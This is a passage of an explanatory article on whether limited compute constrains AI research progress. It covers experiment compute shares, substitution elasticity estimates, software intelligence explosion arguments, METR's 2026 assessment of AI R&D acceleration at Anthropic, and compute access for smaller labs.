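The rest went on experiments at various scales, artificially generated training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

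The shares are rough estimates, because Denain and Wu had to assume how busy the chips were and how much an hour on one cost. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because of failed jobs and debugging, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

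Moving a little compute from experiments to final training runs has a small effect on research, but larger shifts soon leave much less for experiments. If OpenAI had doubled the compute for its final runs in 2024 without buying more, the compute left for everything else would have shrunk by a ninth. A fivefold increase, which is one year's growth at the recent rate, would have cut it by 44 percent, and the company would have had fewer tested ideas to use in the following model.

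### Can researchers replace missing machines?

Researchers can save compute by choosing ideas more carefully, designing better experiments and stopping hopeless runs early. More or smarter researchers, including AI ones, might therefore make up for some of the shortfall in compute. How much depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input replaces another.

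Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is 1, the company uses twice as much compute per researcher and splits its spending between the two in the same proportions as before. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and the company spends a larger share on compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the company can't replace many researchers with compute because each is of little use without the other.

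The usual formula for research effort F is

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).) If σ is below 1 and K stays fixed, F has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. The following table gives the speed of research relative to today's, with compute fixed and γ set at one half.

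| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |

The value of σ matters most for the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the quality of algorithms, A, with the equation

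rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ reflects whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. If σ is below 1, F stops growing at its ceiling, and an explosion requires φ to be above 1. In that case a fixed team of humans could also have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which earlier research found possible.

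### One set of records, two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The 27 observations run from 2014 to 2024, and each covers one company in one year.

The baseline version of the model measures research compute in operations and estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily. The other version measures research compute in near-frontier experiments, the number of training runs the size of the company's own models that it could support, and estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

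Both results come from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. The baseline uses the price of a single operation, which fell far relative to researchers' wages over the period. Companies that spend a larger share on an input as it gets cheaper are substituting it for the other, so in the baseline compute and researchers are substitutes. The other version uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly. Companies that spend a larger share on an input as it gets more expensive apparently can't do without it, so in this version the two are complements.

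Neither estimate is strong. The wages come partly from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff numbers mix researchers with everyone else. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If everything except final runs counts as research, Denain and Wu's later figures put OpenAI's research compute at more than nine times its final training compute. A constant error in the ratio would only shift the fitted line up or down without changing σ, but σ would change if the true ratio changed over the decade. The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run the same every year, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes.

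The baseline result is also fragile. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, below the dividing line. Whitfill has since accepted that σ may not be constant. If it falls as the ratio of labour to compute rises, an acceleration could begin and then fade.

### The case that AI researchers can work around the limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, starts from estimates of σ for other parts of the economy, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87, with about 0.7 for American manufacturing. By the formula, 0.7 means that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up research less than sixfold. Davidson finds any limit below tenfold implausible, because such researchers would have so many ways to use compute better. This is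 a judgment, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, but it shows how strong a claim sceptics make when they apply 0.7 to AI research.

He also doubts that we can learn much about AI research from factory data. Economists typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several factors of ten. Their data also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of having cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one.

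Davidson's most important argument is that research needs compute only to run experiments, so when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute these need relative to the largest run. Davidson replies that if these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed, and it has not. Over the past decade, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen.

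The later finding that the largest compute savings grow with scale weakens this reply. If larger training runs kept the measured rate of savings high, we can't use the past decade to predict what happens when runs stop growing. Epoch AI adds that savings of this kind also make compute a bottleneck for AI self-improvement.

Davidson thinks σ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for compute, is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would hardly slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion but could well stop it later. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds plausible ways around another obstacle, the months it can take to train each new generation of AI.

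Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reach a less favourable result even with σ at 1. In their figures for a leading laboratory, research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, research labour 2.3-fold and the efficiency of software threefold. On a natural logarithmic scale, these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If compute makes up two thirds of the research input, the combined input grew by

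0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

and each 1 percent of extra input improved software by 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.95 percent. With compute fixed, only the labour third can grow, and 1 percent more labour improves software by about 0.32 percent. A doubling of efficiency would double the number of AI researchers, who would then produce only about a third of the next doubling. An explosion needs at least a whole one.

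The two-thirds share could be too low. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If research includes everything except the final runs, compute cost about $4.5 billion, and labour's share was even smaller.

### Longer tasks, later

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's measure of AI ability, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. They assumed that:

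- task length depends on effective compute;
- algorithms improve only through experiments, so compute is the only research input that matters;
- compute for experiments and compute for training grow at the same rate.

Task length and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Together with the assumptions, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional:

future growth in task length = future growth in compute × (past growth in task length / past growth in compute)

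Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, task length would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Each doubling after the slowdown would add seven months of delay. If the slowdown began when models could do tasks that take a person a week, month-long tasks would be about two doublings away and would arrive about 14 months late. Year-long tasks would be between five and six doublings away and would arrive about three years late or more.

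One projection uses OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than on the old trend.

As a check, the team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay nearly the same. Ten times the training compute multiplied task length by about 2.8, and this held fairly well over a 10,000-fold range of compute. Gains levelled off slightly in the largest models. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. Including human researchers in the forecast changes little, since halving the growth of compute still slows the growth in task length by about 45 percent, instead of 50.

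Whitfill and colleagues make clear that the assumption about experiments rules out a software intelligence explosion. The delays they project therefore apply only as long as AI researchers can't substitute for compute.

### Signs that AI already speeds up research

In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing whether AI research and development there was accelerating. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

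METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how much a lack of compute was slowing the researchers.

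Even so, a doubled pace without faster growth in training compute is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' rule. The rule could still hold if compute for experiments grew faster. Anthropic's total spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, though much of that went on serving customers. The public evidence doesn't show whether compute for experiments grew faster or the rule is wrong.

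In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treat METR's finding as the biggest single reason to expect much faster progress. They calculate that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

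Lifland and colleagues' methods give different dates for the AI researcher. Extrapolating from what employees report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to scenarios with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, gives February 2027. Three months before this forecast, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4 percent. It was sensible to revise the forecast because the model had failed a test, but that failure makes the model's new dates less trustworthy. The group published quickly and warns that the modelling may contain errors.

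A 1.7-fold speedup would also require a great deal of extra labour if compute really makes up two thirds of the research input. With compute unchanged, labour would have to rise by a factor of

1.7^3 ≈ 4.9

and by more if part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which AI researchers don't directly speed up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, looked at Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher achieves, though colleagues at METR disagree. A doubling is well short of 4.9. Either the true gain was much larger by October, or labour counts for more than a third, or METR's figures for the acceleration are too high.

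In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project expected training compute and human labour to grow more slowly, and progress to slow as a result, apart from AI's own contribution to research. They disagree with Whitfill and colleagues about that contribution. Timing also matters. OpenAI's projected slowdown begins around 2028, so if the AI researcher arrives in 2027, compute will still be growing fast for its first year or so.

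By contrast, the forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* predicts that human-level AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032 but will learn slowly and be unable to quickly invent a better kind of AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) The speed of building new computing capacity would then still determine the predictable part of the pace of AI progress.

Other forecasters were more cautious than the AI Futures Project. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that the growth of effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert said 20 percent, and the median superforecaster said 8 percent. They answered more than a year before METR's findings at Anthropic.

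### What a flat budget still buys

If spending stopped growing and AI gave no further help, progress would slow but wouldn't stop. Epoch AI notes that constant spending would still add to the stock of chips for years, that the chips would keep improving, and that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so chips added that year made up two thirds of the stock by the end of it. The table shows what happens if spending then stays level and each year's money buys 1.49 times as much computing as the last. It also includes the case in which chips stop improving. No chips wear out in this example, so the later figures are somewhat too high.

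| Years of level spending | Stock if it had kept tripling | Level spending, better chips | Level spending, same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 243 | 14 | 4.3 |

If spending stays level while chips improve, the stock of computing power doubles in the first year, and its growth then slows towards 49 percent a year. After five years, the stock is still 14 times its original size.

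Methods would keep improving too, but more slowly than in the 2020s. If the number of researchers stays fixed while their compute grows 1.49-fold a year, Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that software would become about 1.29 times as efficient each year. Effective compute would then grow about 1.9-fold a year (1.49 × 1.29), and another 10,000-fold gain would take about 14 years, roughly midway between the earlier estimates of six and 23.

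### Who runs short first

A shortage would affect small laboratories before large ones. GPU rental prices rose 30 percent in early 2026. After a rise of that size, a group that has a fixed budget and pays the going rate can run 23 percent fewer experiments. The leading developers have more revenue and sign contracts for years ahead.

In 2025, Anthropic already spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Companies with less compute can use less of it on experiments by copying what has worked elsewhere. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to train on them. Copying would explain why MiniMax could put a larger share of its compute into final training runs, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

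University researchers have far less computing power. In 2024, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, and about two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or less out of five. The team also found that, with tuned software, four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, in 18 days. The original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, so the academic setup needed less than half as many GPU-days.

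Training Pythia-1B takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, and training Grok 4 took nearly 300,000 times as much. A university group could test many ideas on a model the size of Pythia-1B, including ways to make training cheaper. But it couldn't test which of them still help at the scale of a frontier model, so it depends on what AI companies choose to publish about that.
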